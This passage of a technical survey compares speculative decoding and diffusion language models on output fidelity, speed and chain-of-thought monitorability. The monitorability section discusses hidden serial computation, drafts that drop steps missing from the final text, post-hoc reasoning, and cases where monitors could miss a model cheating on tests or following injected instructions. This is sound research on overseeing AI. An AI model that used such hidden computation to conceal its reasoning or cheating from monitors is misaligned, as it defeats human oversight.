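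The TiDAR models' scores also show that their output distribution differs from that of the models they came from. On six programming and mathematics tests, the smaller TiDAR averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.6% for its Qwen parent. The larger one averaged 63.9%, compared with 68.1% for its parent, and its HumanEval score fell from 64.6% to 55.5%. The smaller model's improvement is probably due in part to the extra training, because a left-to-right model fine-tuned with the same recipe did better than TiDAR. TiDAR can exactly reproduce the output of its own left-to-right mode, but not that of the original Qwen model.

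The left-to-right mode isn't always the reference for checking drafts. For each next token, TiDAR has one prediction from that mode and a diffusion prediction from the first mask of the matching group, and it can mix the two before comparing the result with the draft. Relying on the diffusion prediction raised the larger model's average from 63.9% to 65.3%. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion's single-pass mode allows a similar mixture.

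A mixture of this kind still has a well-defined reference distribution. The prediction at the first mask can depend only on the preceding text and the other masks, which contain no information about the text. For a given block size, the mixed prediction therefore depends only on the preceding text, so a program could sample from it one token at a time. The resulting left-to-right distribution would differ from the one that the model's ordinary left-to-right mode produces.

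### A diffusion model as the reference

A developer may instead want to run a diffusion model faster while preserving its output. The reference must then include the sampler. For a masked model, the sampler could fill the position with the highest-confidence prediction in each pass until the block is complete. With greedy token choices, this produces exactly one text for each prompt.

Fu and colleagues used this reference to estimate how much faster diffusion could become. They first decoded each block one token per pass and saved the result, then looked for the fewest passes that would produce the same block. Filling every position where the model's current prediction matched the saved text could lead to a different block, because each filled token changes the predictions for the others. Their search therefore simulated the remaining passes and filled the largest group of positions it found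 that still led to the saved text. With blocks of 32 tokens, it filled 7.6 positions per pass on average. This figure is an upper limit for other decoders, but the search itself can't be used for decoding because it needs the saved text in advance.

A usable decoder has to guess several steps ahead and check the guesses, which takes more computation with a diffusion model than with a left-to-right one. When a left-to-right model processes eight drafts, no position attends to the drafts after it, so one pass over eight positions produces all the distributions needed for the test. In a model with attention in both directions, every position attends to all eight drafts. To reproduce the slow procedure, the program can make eight copies of the block, with no drafts in the first, one in the second and so on, and run them as a batch. For a block of 32 tokens, that means processing 256 positions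 instead of eight.

The acceptance proof also applies here, with the tokens settled so far taking the place of the preceding text. Each copy supplies the target's distribution for the next position to be filled, and the program must also check that the sampler would have chosen that position next. *Free Draft-and-Verification* belongs to this group, and its greedy outputs matched those of the unaccelerated diffusion model.

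Such a decoder has the same weaknesses as its reference. The wide-window sampler in Makarov's tests of LLaDA solved only about 36% of GSM8K problems, and a lossless accelerator for it would score about the same.

A further difficulty with DiffusionGemma is that its sampler can change every token in every step, so the program can't build up a list of settled tokens. An exact accelerator would have to reproduce both the distribution of whole blocks and the self-conditioning signal.

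### Lenient checks and faulty ones

The lenient mixture of target and draft distributions that Zorel's team analysed allows some of the clashes that the exact rule removes when the drafter is a diffusion model. In the example with two cities, after "New", the target's distribution for "York" and "Angeles" is (1, 0) and the drafter's is (0.5, 0.5). If the developer allows the distribution to change by 0.05, the mixture is (0.95, 0.05), and the program follows "New" with "Angeles" 5% of the time.

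This happens only if the drafter proposed both words in the same round. If the previous round ended with "New", the drafter has that word as context when it starts the next block and will propose "York". The probability of "Angeles" therefore depends on both the text and where the last round ended. A lenient mixture lets the drafter's state influence the next token, which the exact rule does not, so in general no left-to-right model with fixed settings describes the output. Leviathan's lenience rule would not allow this particular error, because it never accepts a token to which the target gives zero probability.

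A programming mistake can have a similar effect. I-DLM is a family of converted Qwen models, including a variant that resembles Uno in freezing the original weights and using adapters for drafting. Its developers argue that this variant is lossless. Sahoo's team inspected the published code and found that it always drafts the most likely token but applies the acceptance rule as if it had drawn the token at random. As the earlier example with three candidates showed, this makes the drafter's most likely token appear too often in the output.

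Sahoo and colleagues trained adapters for this variant and ran them with the published sampler. The adapters scored 63.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.7% for the original Qwen model, but their average over 12 tests was only one point lower, at 75.6% compared with 76.6%. With Uno's sampler, the same adapters averaged 76.0% and the developers' own adapters averaged 76.5%. These differences are too small to prove much, and the mismatch in the code is stronger evidence. The mismatch is also easy to correct because the fault is in the sampler, not the model.

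The table lists the reference for each method and assumes a correct implementation unless otherwise noted. "Original weights" are the weights of the model the developers started from.

| Method | Drafter | Checker | Reference model | Original weights changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDiff | Separate masked diffusion model, several steps | Original model | Original model | No |
| SpecDiff-2 | Large pretrained diffusion model | Original model | Original model | No |
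| DFlash | Small block drafter that reads the target's features, one step | Original model | Original model | No |
| Uno | Original model with adapters on, one step | Original model with adapters off | Original model | No |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, self-speculation | Converted model in diffusion mode | Converted model in left-to-right mode | Converted model in left-to-right mode | Yes |
| TiDAR | Converted model in diffusion mode | Converted model in left-to-right mode, or a mixture of both modes | The same mode or mixture, one token at a time | Yes |
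| Free Draft-and-Verification | Diffusion model | The same diffusion model | The diffusion model with its ordinary sampler | No |
| I-DLM with adapters, published sampler | Original model with adapters on | Original model with a mismatched rule | None | No |
| Lenient mixture with a diffusion drafter | Any diffusion drafter | Original model with a relaxed rule | None in general | No |

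## What each method does to readable reasoning

Developers read a model's reasoning trace partly to find out what the model is about to do. A common way to supervise an AI agent is to have a second model review its actions and reasoning text and stop the agent before it causes harm, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* points out that some misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in the input, often shows up only in the trace. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this evidence fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Changing how a model generates text is one such decision.

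### Opaque serial depth

Hard problems often require a long chain of dependent steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use opaque serial depth to measure how much of such a chain a model can complete without readable intermediate steps. It is the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through a state people can read.

To calculate opaque serial depth, researchers treat the whole process of generating a text as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers. Operations that can run side by side count as one step, so adding eight numbers has a depth of 3 (four additions, then two, then one). The researchers mark the states that people can read, normally the prompt and every written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked state to another that doesn't pass through a third. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size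 that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper limits.

For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the limit is

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T,$$

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Writing 7,000 tokens of reasoning hardly increases it, because each written token is readable and the count starts again from there. If the model passed itself unreadable vectors instead of those 7,000 tokens, the steps would form one long hidden chain with a depth of about 80 million.

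The result depends heavily on which states count as readable, and there is no precise test for that. Brown-Cohen's team suggests judging readability by whether a reader can use the state to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and by what training optimised the state for. A state that developers trained to resemble human writing is probably readable, but heavy training towards other goals makes this less likely.

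### Exact verification

The definitions imply that speculative decoding with an exact acceptance rule does not change readable reasoning. This is a two-part deduction, not an experimental result.

The first concerns the trace. A lossless method gives every text the same probability as the reference model does. If m(x) is the probability that a monitor flags the text x, then

$$\sum_x P_{\text{method}}(x)\, m(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{reference}}(x)\, m(x).$$

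If a monitor catches 80% of the reference model's harmful traces, it will still catch 80% after the developer adds a drafter, and its false alarm rate will stay the same.

The second part concerns hidden computation. The program deletes the stored keys and values of rejected drafts, so the target model bases each token on the kept text alone, just as in ordinary decoding. The drafter does add computation that people can't read, but given the text so far, the next token is independent of the drafter's state. Ordinary decoding produces the same distribution without any drafter, and opaque serial depth uses the shallowest circuit available, so the drafter adds nothing to it. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth for functions. This argument extends the definition to random samples.)

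The same argument applies to Jacobi decoding that runs until the tokens are confirmed. If developers have retrained a model to draft for itself, the argument applies to the retrained model's reasoning trace but not to the original model's.

The argument fails under lenient acceptance because the drafter's state can then influence the text, though the influence may be small. If the rule keeps each next-token distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the target's, a change in the drafter's state can shift that distribution by at most 0.1. The hidden chain also stays short if the drafter restarts from the kept text in every round.

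Some methods depart further from the target by accepting whole reasoning steps. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes SpecReason, in which a small model writes a step and the target rates its quality from 1 to 10. The trace is still ordinary text, but the small model has chosen the words in accepted steps. If the target would have mentioned that it was exploiting a flaw in a test and the small model's step omits this, the step may still get a high rating, and the monitor would then miss the evidence.

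### An unchanged trace can still mislead

A faithful trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Exact verification can't make a trace more faithful, and the traces of left-to-right models have known weaknesses.

These models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations that predicts this answer. Pushing the activations along that direction changed the final answer far more than equal pushes in unrelated directions, so the model was using the information encoded there. Models settle early more often on easier tasks, according to work cited in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026).

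A trace can be wrong even when the model needs it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models with swapped traces lost accuracy on grade-school mathematics only when the problems became large. This suggests that the models needed the trace for large problems, but a monitor reading it would still have seen the wrong derivation.

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but a better model can do more within the same limit.

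### What there is to read in a diffusion model

In a diffusion model, someone looking for the reasoning has three things to inspect: the finished text, the drafts of the block after each denoising step, and any vectors that the model passes between steps. Speculative decoding has counterparts to all three:

| | Exact speculative decoding | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text | Same distribution as the reference model's | Result of the last denoising step in each block |
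| Intermediate drafts | Rejected tokens, with no effect on the text's probabilities | The whole block after each step, which the next step takes as input |
| Vectors | The drafter's activations, with no effect on the text's probabilities | The self-conditioning signal, which the next step also takes as input |

Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined all three in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* They distinguish understanding the model's state at a given moment from understanding the procedure that links one state to the next. The order of the words in a left-to-right trace gives a reader at least some idea of the procedure, but a diffusion model's finished text doesn't show which words the model generated first.

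### The depth of DiffusionGemma

Engels's team calculated upper limits on opaque serial depth for texts of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, left to right | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

All three figures are somewhat too high because the software counts a sorting operation that mixture-of-experts models use only for efficiency. The largest figure also assumes 48 denoising steps. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make its depth roughly 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4. The count restarts with each block because the finished text of the previous block is readable.

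Large depth allows a model to do hidden reasoning, but the model may not do it. Looped Transformers, for example, gain extra hidden depth by rerunning their layers for each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although more loops did reduce monitorability in some stress tests.

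Whether DiffusionGemma's reasoning is readable depends almost entirely on whether its self-conditioning signal is readable. A reader can recover the likely tokens from the probabilities behind the signal, but the model might also use the thousands of small probabilities that no one would look at.

Engels and colleagues therefore removed most of this information and tested whether the model got worse. In one version, they kept only the k most likely tokens at each position, and in another only the tokens with a probability of at least p. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so the probabilities of the kept tokens did not change. They tested the model on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with reasoning switched on.

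Keeping only eight of the 262,000 tokens at each position was enough to match the unmodified model's scores on these tests, and so was keeping only tokens with a probability of at least 0.03. The result is an average, so particular problems may still depend on the discarded part of the signal. The restricted signal also includes the exact probabilities of the kept tokens, so it contains slightly more information than a list of words.

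### What the model was considering

A short list of tokens helps a reader only if the tokens mean something. Engels's team had DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, running all 48 steps for every block. At each step, they compared the likely tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token at its own position or up to ten positions away, or was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to one of those final tokens.

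More than 85% of the tokens with a probability above 0.03 met this standard, even in the first steps. The standard is generous, but at most about 1,070 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, can meet it at any position, so random tokens would rarely pass. Commas and other very common tokens could pass by chance more often. Most of the signal therefore seems to be guesses about what to write nearby. The unexplained tokens may also be readable, for example as words from a sentence that the model later abandoned.

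The eight most likely tokens were much harder to explain, especially late in the process, when the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven have tiny probabilities. Those seven are probably noise, but the audit could not rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The probability threshold is the better basis for calling the signal readable, because it preserves performance without keeping these tokens.

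### The monitorability comparison

The audit then tested whether a monitor could work out what the models had done from their reasoning and answers. It used 12 public sets of tasks of three kinds:

- In nine sets, the testers changed something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. The monitor had to infer whether the change had affected the model's reasoning.
- Two sets contained problems that require a known theorem, and the monitor had to find evidence that the model had used it.
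- In one set, the testers removed the image from a question about a chart, to see whether the model would falsely claim to have completed the task.

Only six of these sets allowed a comparison. In five others, the changed prompt barely affected at least one of the two models, and DiffusionGemma never lied about the missing chart. The six comparable sets included science and mathematics questions with plain or encrypted hints, moral judgements in which the user gave an opinion first, and the two sets on theorems.

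The score for each set was G-mean², the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. DiffusionGemma scored similarly to Gemma 4, which is good evidence that DiffusionGemma's finished text remains useful for detecting the influence of hints and opinions. The results provide little evidence about deception because the only test of lying was dropped.

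DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter reasoning on every set, which should have made it harder to monitor, since longer traces are generally easier. But its answers ran over many blocks, so a long argument had to pass through finished, readable text many times. The comparison doesn't show how well a monitor would do if all the reasoning fitted into one block of 256 tokens, where the model has the most freedom.

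### Reasoning out of order

Engels and colleagues also tracked individual answers from step to step. When they asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, its predictions after one step already left every position beyond 55 empty, although most of the words were still uncertain. The finished answer had 50 tokens. When they asked for other numbers of sentences, the model's length estimate was close to the final length after the first step and almost perfect by the third.

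In another test, the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. Early on, its predictions were split between one-digit and two-digit answers, with 12 the leading two-digit candidate. A second digit would move every later word one position to the right, so the predictions contained two versions of the sentence, offset by one position. The model then settled on 9, worked out the square roots, and corrected the answer to 8. The finished text shows none of these changes. In other cases, the model committed to a wrong answer too early and could not change it.

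The audit calls this mixture of two sentences sequence smearing. In a simpler form, token smearing, a word is likely to appear but its position is not yet settled. While writing a function to check brackets, the model gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions before choosing among them. It also often wrote programs out of order, starting with the outline and the main loop and later adding variables and comments higher up.

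The most important case for monitoring involved a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in 5, 8, 13, 21. The prompt told the model to replace every 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". The model needs the 13 to calculate 21, but the finished text must not contain it. DiffusionGemma sometimes solved this by writing the 3, calculating the later terms from it, and then replacing it with "Gold", so a draft contained a necessary step that is missing from the finished text. A reader can easily guess the missing step here, but the same procedure could remove a step that no one would guess.

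The saved drafts make such steps visible, although a monitor has to read far more text. A 4,000-token answer with 12 steps per block produces 48,000 tokens of drafts, even with one candidate per position. The drafts also contain information that a finished left-to-right text lacks. Asaria and colleagues found that the model's certainty when it accepted tokens helped predict whether its answers to GSM8K mathematics problems were right. Ranking answers by this certainty placed a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time, but did no better than chance on factual questions.

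Engels's team warns that these results may not hold for other diffusion models. DiffusionGemma started as a left-to-right model, and its signal is made of averaged token vectors, which pushes it towards readable words. Larger blocks, a different kind of signal, or extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could make the intermediate states harder to read. The team also points out that mapping a vector to words may make deceptive reasoning look harmless, and that it did not test a monitor in real use.

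### Does the model calculate with the hidden signal?

A follow-up study by other researchers looked for problems on which DiffusionGemma needs more than its top guesses. It began with the restriction test, in which performance had dropped when the signal contained fewer than eight tokens per position. That drop might mean that the model was using the alternatives to reason. The study found that the restricted model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer.

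Higher temperatures, a maximum of 96 steps instead of 48, and a combined entropy limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1 largely prevented the repetition. With these settings, the model performed well using only the single most likely token at each position. Most of the earlier drop in performance was therefore a side effect of the sampler, which strengthens the case that ordinary reasoning doesn't depend on hidden alternatives.

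The model can still calculate with them. In one experiment, it had to choose a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally chose G and then wrote J. Partway through, the researchers added some probability for H to the signal at the first position, but kept G as the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K. Someone reading only the top guesses would have seen G followed by K, with no visible reason for the K.

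When the researchers added several letters at once, the matching answers all became likelier together more often than chance would explain, so the model was shifting several letters in parallel. This may be a special case, since moving every letter by the same amount is a simple operation on vectors. They found no significant effect when the task was to multiply the letter's position by three.

They also found a case without adding anything to the signal. Asked for a palindrome made of whole words, the model first drafted "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", then switched to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase started with almost no probability and gradually gained on the first. When the researchers removed the second phrase's probability from the signal, the model didn't switch. Engels and colleagues had suspected that the model could hold two sentences with different meanings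 at once, but had found no convincing example.

In both cases, the hidden content was a set of possible words with their probabilities. A monitor can read it, but only by checking more than the most likely token. The study found no reasoning in the signal that was both complex and unreadable, though a search of this kind can't show that none exists.

The researchers also tested when the answer depends on the written reasoning. They replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens fixed through all the steps, and checked whether the answer changed. On easy problems, the answer tended to settle early and stay the same despite the random tokens, so the model was adding the explanation afterwards. On harder problems, the answer usually settled only after the reasoning had, and the random tokens changed it more often. Left-to-right models show a similar difference between easy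 and hard tasks.

### Early answers in other diffusion models

Most of the evidence on other diffusion models concerns faithfulness rather than how well monitors perform. It comes largely from the masked model LLaDA and shows that answers often appear early in decoding. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that LLaDA and Dream could give the correct answer after half of their steps in up to 99% of cases.

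Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave LLaDA 500 factual claims with evidence and asked for a verdict and a short justification. The model settled on the verdict in the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. In that case, the justification comes first in the finished text, although the model wrote the verdict before it.

Forcing the model to delay its verdict lowered its accuracy, from 86.2% with no delay to 71.9% when it had to write 90% of its output first. It often had the right verdict early on, then made mistakes in the justification and changed the verdict because of them.

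Devasier also fixed a wrong verdict in advance and had the model fill in the rest. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, it defended the wrong verdict, mostly through faulty logic or invented facts. When the model chose a verdict after reading these flawed justifications, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% after reading justifications written by people. The justification can influence the verdict, but the model normally reaches its verdict before writing the justification.

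This task may exaggerate the problem. The prompt already contained the evidence. The two left-to-right models also did about equally well whether they wrote the verdict first or last, so all three models probably didn't need the justification to reach their verdicts. Mathematics with many dependent steps would be a harder test.

Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, found that the order in which a model fills in digits can also cause arithmetic errors. Adding 1995 and 3006 from right to left means carrying a 1 through the two middle columns, which gives 5001. A model that writes the first digit before working out the carry is likely to write 4. On 200 additions in which a carry had to pass through 28 columns, LLaDA got 8.5% wrong when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, and none wrong when it was made to work from right to left. The finished sum doesn't show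 which order the model used, so a reader would need the drafts to find the cause of a mistake.

Speeding up a diffusion model can alter these patterns further. In *Fast & Faithful*, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde tested LLaDA with dLLM-Cache, which reuses results from earlier denoising steps instead of recalculating them. Unlike exact verification, dLLM-Cache doesn't preserve the model's output. Generation became 1.78 times as fast, but the share of GSM8K problems solved fell from 39.7% to 36.8%.

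Aggarwal and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether the final answer would be correct. At the last step, the predictions were right 83.5% of the time without caching and 76.0% with it. In the first half of the process, the figures were 63.9% and 64.2%. They conclude that information about the answer appears early and that caching mostly preserves it.

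The evidence that early intermediate states carry information about whether the answer will be correct is weak. LLaDA got more than 60% of the problems wrong, so unless the test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, always predicting "wrong" would do almost as well as the early classifiers. Predicting correctness also can't show whether the written reasoning caused the answer. Aggarwal's team proposed testing that by changing intermediate states, but left the experiment for later work.

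Developers can also choose diffusion to make a model more readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion design because diffusion's training objective and attention pattern suit this goal. A module before the output layer forces every prediction to pass through a set of explicit concepts. When someone changes a concept, the model can express the change wherever it fits in the text, while a left-to-right model would have to express it in the next word.

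## How fast each method is at different loads

Diffusion changes a model's text, and developers accept that in exchange for speed. The speedup depends mainly on how many requests the chip is serving. For a single user, DiffusionGemma is about seven times as fast as Gemma 4. With more than about 32 users on the same chip, Gemma 4 produces more text in total than DiffusionGemma.

### Four measures of speed

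The first measure is tokens per forward pass. For DiffusionGemma, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* counts every denoising step as a pass, plus the pass that stores the keys and values of each finished block except the last:

$$\text{tokens per pass} = \frac{\text{output tokens}}{\text{denoising steps} + \text{blocks} - 1}.$$

The second is the time a pass takes. Dividing one by the other gives the third measure, the speed a single user sees:

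$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{\text{tokens per pass}}{\text{seconds per pass}}.$$

The fourth, total throughput, is the sum of all users' speeds on the machine. As the batch grows, total throughput usually rises and each user's speed falls.

For methods with a drafter, it is easier to calculate speed over whole rounds, dividing the tokens gained per round by the total time for drafting and checking. Papers don't always distinguish rounds from passes. Fu and colleagues report six tokens per forward pass for the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, but this is the average per round of self-speculation, and each round takes two passes.

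### One user on one H100

DeepMind's team timed DiffusionGemma on an H100 with eight-bit numbers (FP8), 4,096 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. A pass took 13.56 milliseconds. Over seven tests, the model gained an average of 19.74 tokens per pass, so its speed was

$$\frac{19.74}{0.01356\ \text{s}} = 1{,}456\ \text{tokens per second}.$$

Gemma 4 generated 204 tokens per second without drafting and 303 with its multi-token prediction drafter. DiffusionGemma was 7.1 times as fast as Gemma 4 without drafting and 4.8 times as fast as Gemma 4 with the drafter.

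A pass over 256 tokens takes only about three times as long as a pass over one, because the extra tokens mostly use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Three operations cause most of the extra time:

- The expert layers take 4.3 times as long, because the larger pass needs about ten times as many experts.
- Attention takes 4 times as long.
- Sampling takes 3.06 milliseconds instead of 0.56, because the program has to compute probabilities for 262,000 vocabulary entries at 256 positions, along with the self-conditioning signal.

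Everything else takes at most twice as long. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, DeepMind's team expects the layers that replace the experts to take less than twice as long too.

The exact ratio for time on the chip is 3.2. Each pass of either model also includes about a millisecond of other work, such as turning tokens into text, which lengthens the short pass proportionally more and lowers the ratio of total times to 2.77. Dividing 19.74 by 2.77 gives the 7.1-fold speed-up.

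The speed also depends on the text. With reasoning on, DiffusionGemma generated 951 tokens per second on Codeforces problems and 1,866 on GSM8K. Its outputs are also shorter, so an average one takes less than 3 seconds, compared with about 24 for Gemma 4 with its drafter. Some of the time saved comes from reasoning less, which probably lowers its accuracy.

### How strong was the baseline?

DeepMind's team credits the best speculative methods with 3 to 6 tokens per pass, but lists only 1.40 for Gemma 4 with its drafter. That figure is too low to match the measured speed of 303 tokens per second. Plain decoding runs at 204 tokens per second, so 1.40 tokens per pass would give 1.40 × 204 = 286 tokens per second if each pass took the same time. The speed should be even lower, since drafting takes time and checking several tokens means reading more experts.

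Different prompt lengths may explain the mismatch. The team measured the drafter on SPEED-Bench, whose prompts may be shorter than the 4,096 tokens used to time DiffusionGemma, and a pass is faster when the context is short. If the prompts were shorter, the speeds of 204 and 303 were measured under different conditions, and the drafter's true speed-up is uncertain.

A stronger drafter would narrow the gap considerably. The table multiplies Gemma 4's plain speed by the tokens gained per round, first assuming that a round takes no longer than an ordinary step, then that it takes 1.5 times as long:

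| Tokens per round | Speed if drafting and checking add no time | Speed if a round takes 1.5 times as long | DiffusionGemma's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 286 | 190 | 5.1 to 7.6 times |
| 3 | 612 | 408 | 2.4 to 3.6 times |
| 6 | 1,224 | 816 | 1.2 to 1.8 times |

DiffusionGemma is faster in every row. To match its speed, Gemma 4 would have to generate 7.1 tokens per round if rounds took no longer, or 10.7 if they took 1.5 times as long. But being two or three times faster is a much weaker argument for changing the model than being five times faster.

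It is less clear whether a drafter for this model could do so well. Ma and colleagues tested the same Gemma 4 model with Google's drafter on code prompts, using an H100 and 16-bit numbers. With one request at a time, drafting cut the energy per token by 39%, so each joule produced 1.6 times as many tokens. If the chip drew about the same power in both runs, the speed-up was also about 1.6 times, close to the ratio of 1.5 between the speeds of 303 and 204. The speed of 303 therefore looks reasonable for this drafter, and the figure of 1.40 tokens per pass looks doubtful.

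Mixture-of-experts models are hard to speed up with speculative decoding at low load, because checking each extra token activates more experts. On the dense 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the best drafter cut energy per token by 77%, giving 4.3 times as many tokens per joule. Comparing a dense model using that drafter with a diffusion version of the same model would be more informative, although diffusion passes would also be relatively more efficient without experts.

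### Speeds for a single user

The figures below come from different models and chips, so the last column is more useful than the raw speeds. It compares each system with ordinary left-to-right decoding on the same hardware. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion is compared with the same weights in left-to-right mode, and DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4.

| System | Hardware | Precision | Batch size | Tokens per second | Speed-up |
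|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 with its drafter | 1 H100 | FP8 | 1 | 303 | 1.5 |
| DiffusionGemma | 1 H100 | FP8 | 1 | 1,456 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with EAGLE-3 | 1 H200 | BF16 | 1 | 289 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with DFlash | 1 H200 | BF16 | 1 | 369 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with Uno | 1 H200 | BF16 | 1 | 445 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B, self-speculation | 1 RTX Pro 6000 | FP8 | 1 | 277 | 3.5 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 8B, self-speculation | 1 DGX Spark | FP8 | 1 | 77.5 | 3.1 |

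Weight precision affects speed. FP8 weights take half as long to read as BF16 weights, but DeepMind's team puts the typical speedup from FP8 at about 1.5 times. When Sahoo and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma in BF16 on an H200, it generated 836 tokens per second.

Software can affect speed even more. In DeepMind's comparison, the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion generated only 49 tokens per second on an H100 in diffusion mode, at 1.79 tokens per pass. That works out to 37 milliseconds per pass. An H100 can read the model's 28 GB of weights in about 8 milliseconds, so most of the time was probably overhead. Sahoo's team got 290 tokens per second from the same model with self-speculation on an H200.

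Mercury 2 is available only through its provider's interface, so outsiders have to infer its speed from response times. DeepMind's team fitted the formula

$$\text{total time} = \alpha \times \text{input tokens} + \beta \times \text{output tokens} + \gamma$$

to many requests, where γ covers fixed delays such as the network, and took 1/β as the writing speed. This gave 600 tokens per second over seven tests and 489 over two of them. The higher figure is slightly inflated by runs in which the model got stuck and wrote 50,000 tokens unusually fast. Inception Labs reports about 1,000 tokens per second on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis a median of 987. All of these could be right, since they reflect different hardware, traffic and prompts.

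### Why left-to-right models overtake

DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions to produce about 20 tokens, or about 13 positions per token, compared with one for plain decoding. With a single user, the extra arithmetic adds little time because the hardware has spare capacity, but requests from other users gradually use it up.

An H100 needs roughly 295 tokens per pass before multiplying by a weight matrix takes as long as reading it. FP8 doesn't change this number, because it doubles the speed of arithmetic and halves the size of the weights. In Gemma 4's expert layers, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, so an average expert receives one token in 16. These layers therefore need 16 × 295, or about 4,700 tokens, to fully use the arithmetic units. Eighteen DiffusionGemma requests provide about that many, so the spare arithmetic capacity runs out at roughly that load.

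Beyond this point, DiffusionGemma's passes lengthen in proportion to the number of requests, and its total throughput stops growing. Gemma 4 with four drafted tokens per request processes only 160 positions per pass at 32 requests, so it can still take on more users with little slowdown. The calculation assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts and that the chip reaches its peak speed, but it roughly agrees with DeepMind's measurements, in which Gemma 4 with its drafter began to overtake DiffusionGemma in total throughput at around 32 concurrent requests.

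The crossover could move, because DeepMind's team had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for more than one request at a time. The team expects large gains at bigger batch sizes from computing the sampling step over only the most likely tokens.

Sahoo's team found an earlier limit in their BF16 test, where DiffusionGemma's total throughput peaked at 1,136 tokens per second, only a third more than it gave a single user. The left-to-right model they trained for Uno went from 176 tokens per second with one request to 3,577 with 64. The models and software differ too much to compare the totals directly, but the left-to-right model's throughput clearly grew more with load.

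### Uno, DFlash and EAGLE-3 under load

Methods that check short drafts keep their advantage for longer. Sahoo and colleagues compared three of them on Qwen3-8B, using one H200, BF16 and a temperature of 1. Every request had 1,024 input tokens and 8,192 output tokens. The table shows total tokens per second, with the fastest setting of each method at each load:

| Requests at once | Plain decoding | EAGLE-3 | DFlash | Uno |
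|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 289 | 369 | 445 |
| 4 | 653 | 906 | 1,296 | 1,420 |
| 16 | 1,933 | 2,429 | 3,315 | 3,814 |
| 64 | 3,662 | 4,944 | 5,351 | 5,733 |

At 64 requests, the most that fit in memory, all three methods were still faster than plain decoding. Uno gave each user 90 tokens per second, compared with 57 for plain decoding.

Sahoo and colleagues' headline claims for Uno are higher than these measurements. They claim speed-ups of up to 3 times overall and up to 2 times at the largest batch. The corresponding speed-ups in the table are 2.5 and 1.6 times, and those for the model they trained from scratch are 2.2 and 1.5 times.

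The server has to shorten its drafts as load rises to stay faster than decoding without drafts. Uno was fastest with a tree of 32 branches for one or two concurrent requests, with blocks of 8 tokens for 8 to 32 requests, and with blocks of 4 tokens for 64. Keeping the 32-branch tree at 64 requests would have given 3,138 tokens per second, which is slower than not drafting.

Uno's lead over DFlash may also depend on which drafter Sahoo's team used. The public drafter yielded only 2.74 tokens per round in their tests, compared with at least 4.7 for the drafters that Chen and colleagues trained on reasoning traces. A DFlash round took 7.4 milliseconds, compared with 13.4 for Uno, which runs the large model twice per round. With 4.7 tokens per round, DFlash would write about 630 tokens per second for one user, compared with Uno's 445. This is only an estimate because the two teams used different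 tests, but a better-trained drafter could easily change the ranking.

Speed at large batches also helps reinforcement learning, where the model writes many attempts at once. Sahoo's team reports that Uno made the whole training process up to 40% faster, mainly for mathematics and programming. Uno helped less when the model spent most of its time waiting for tools.

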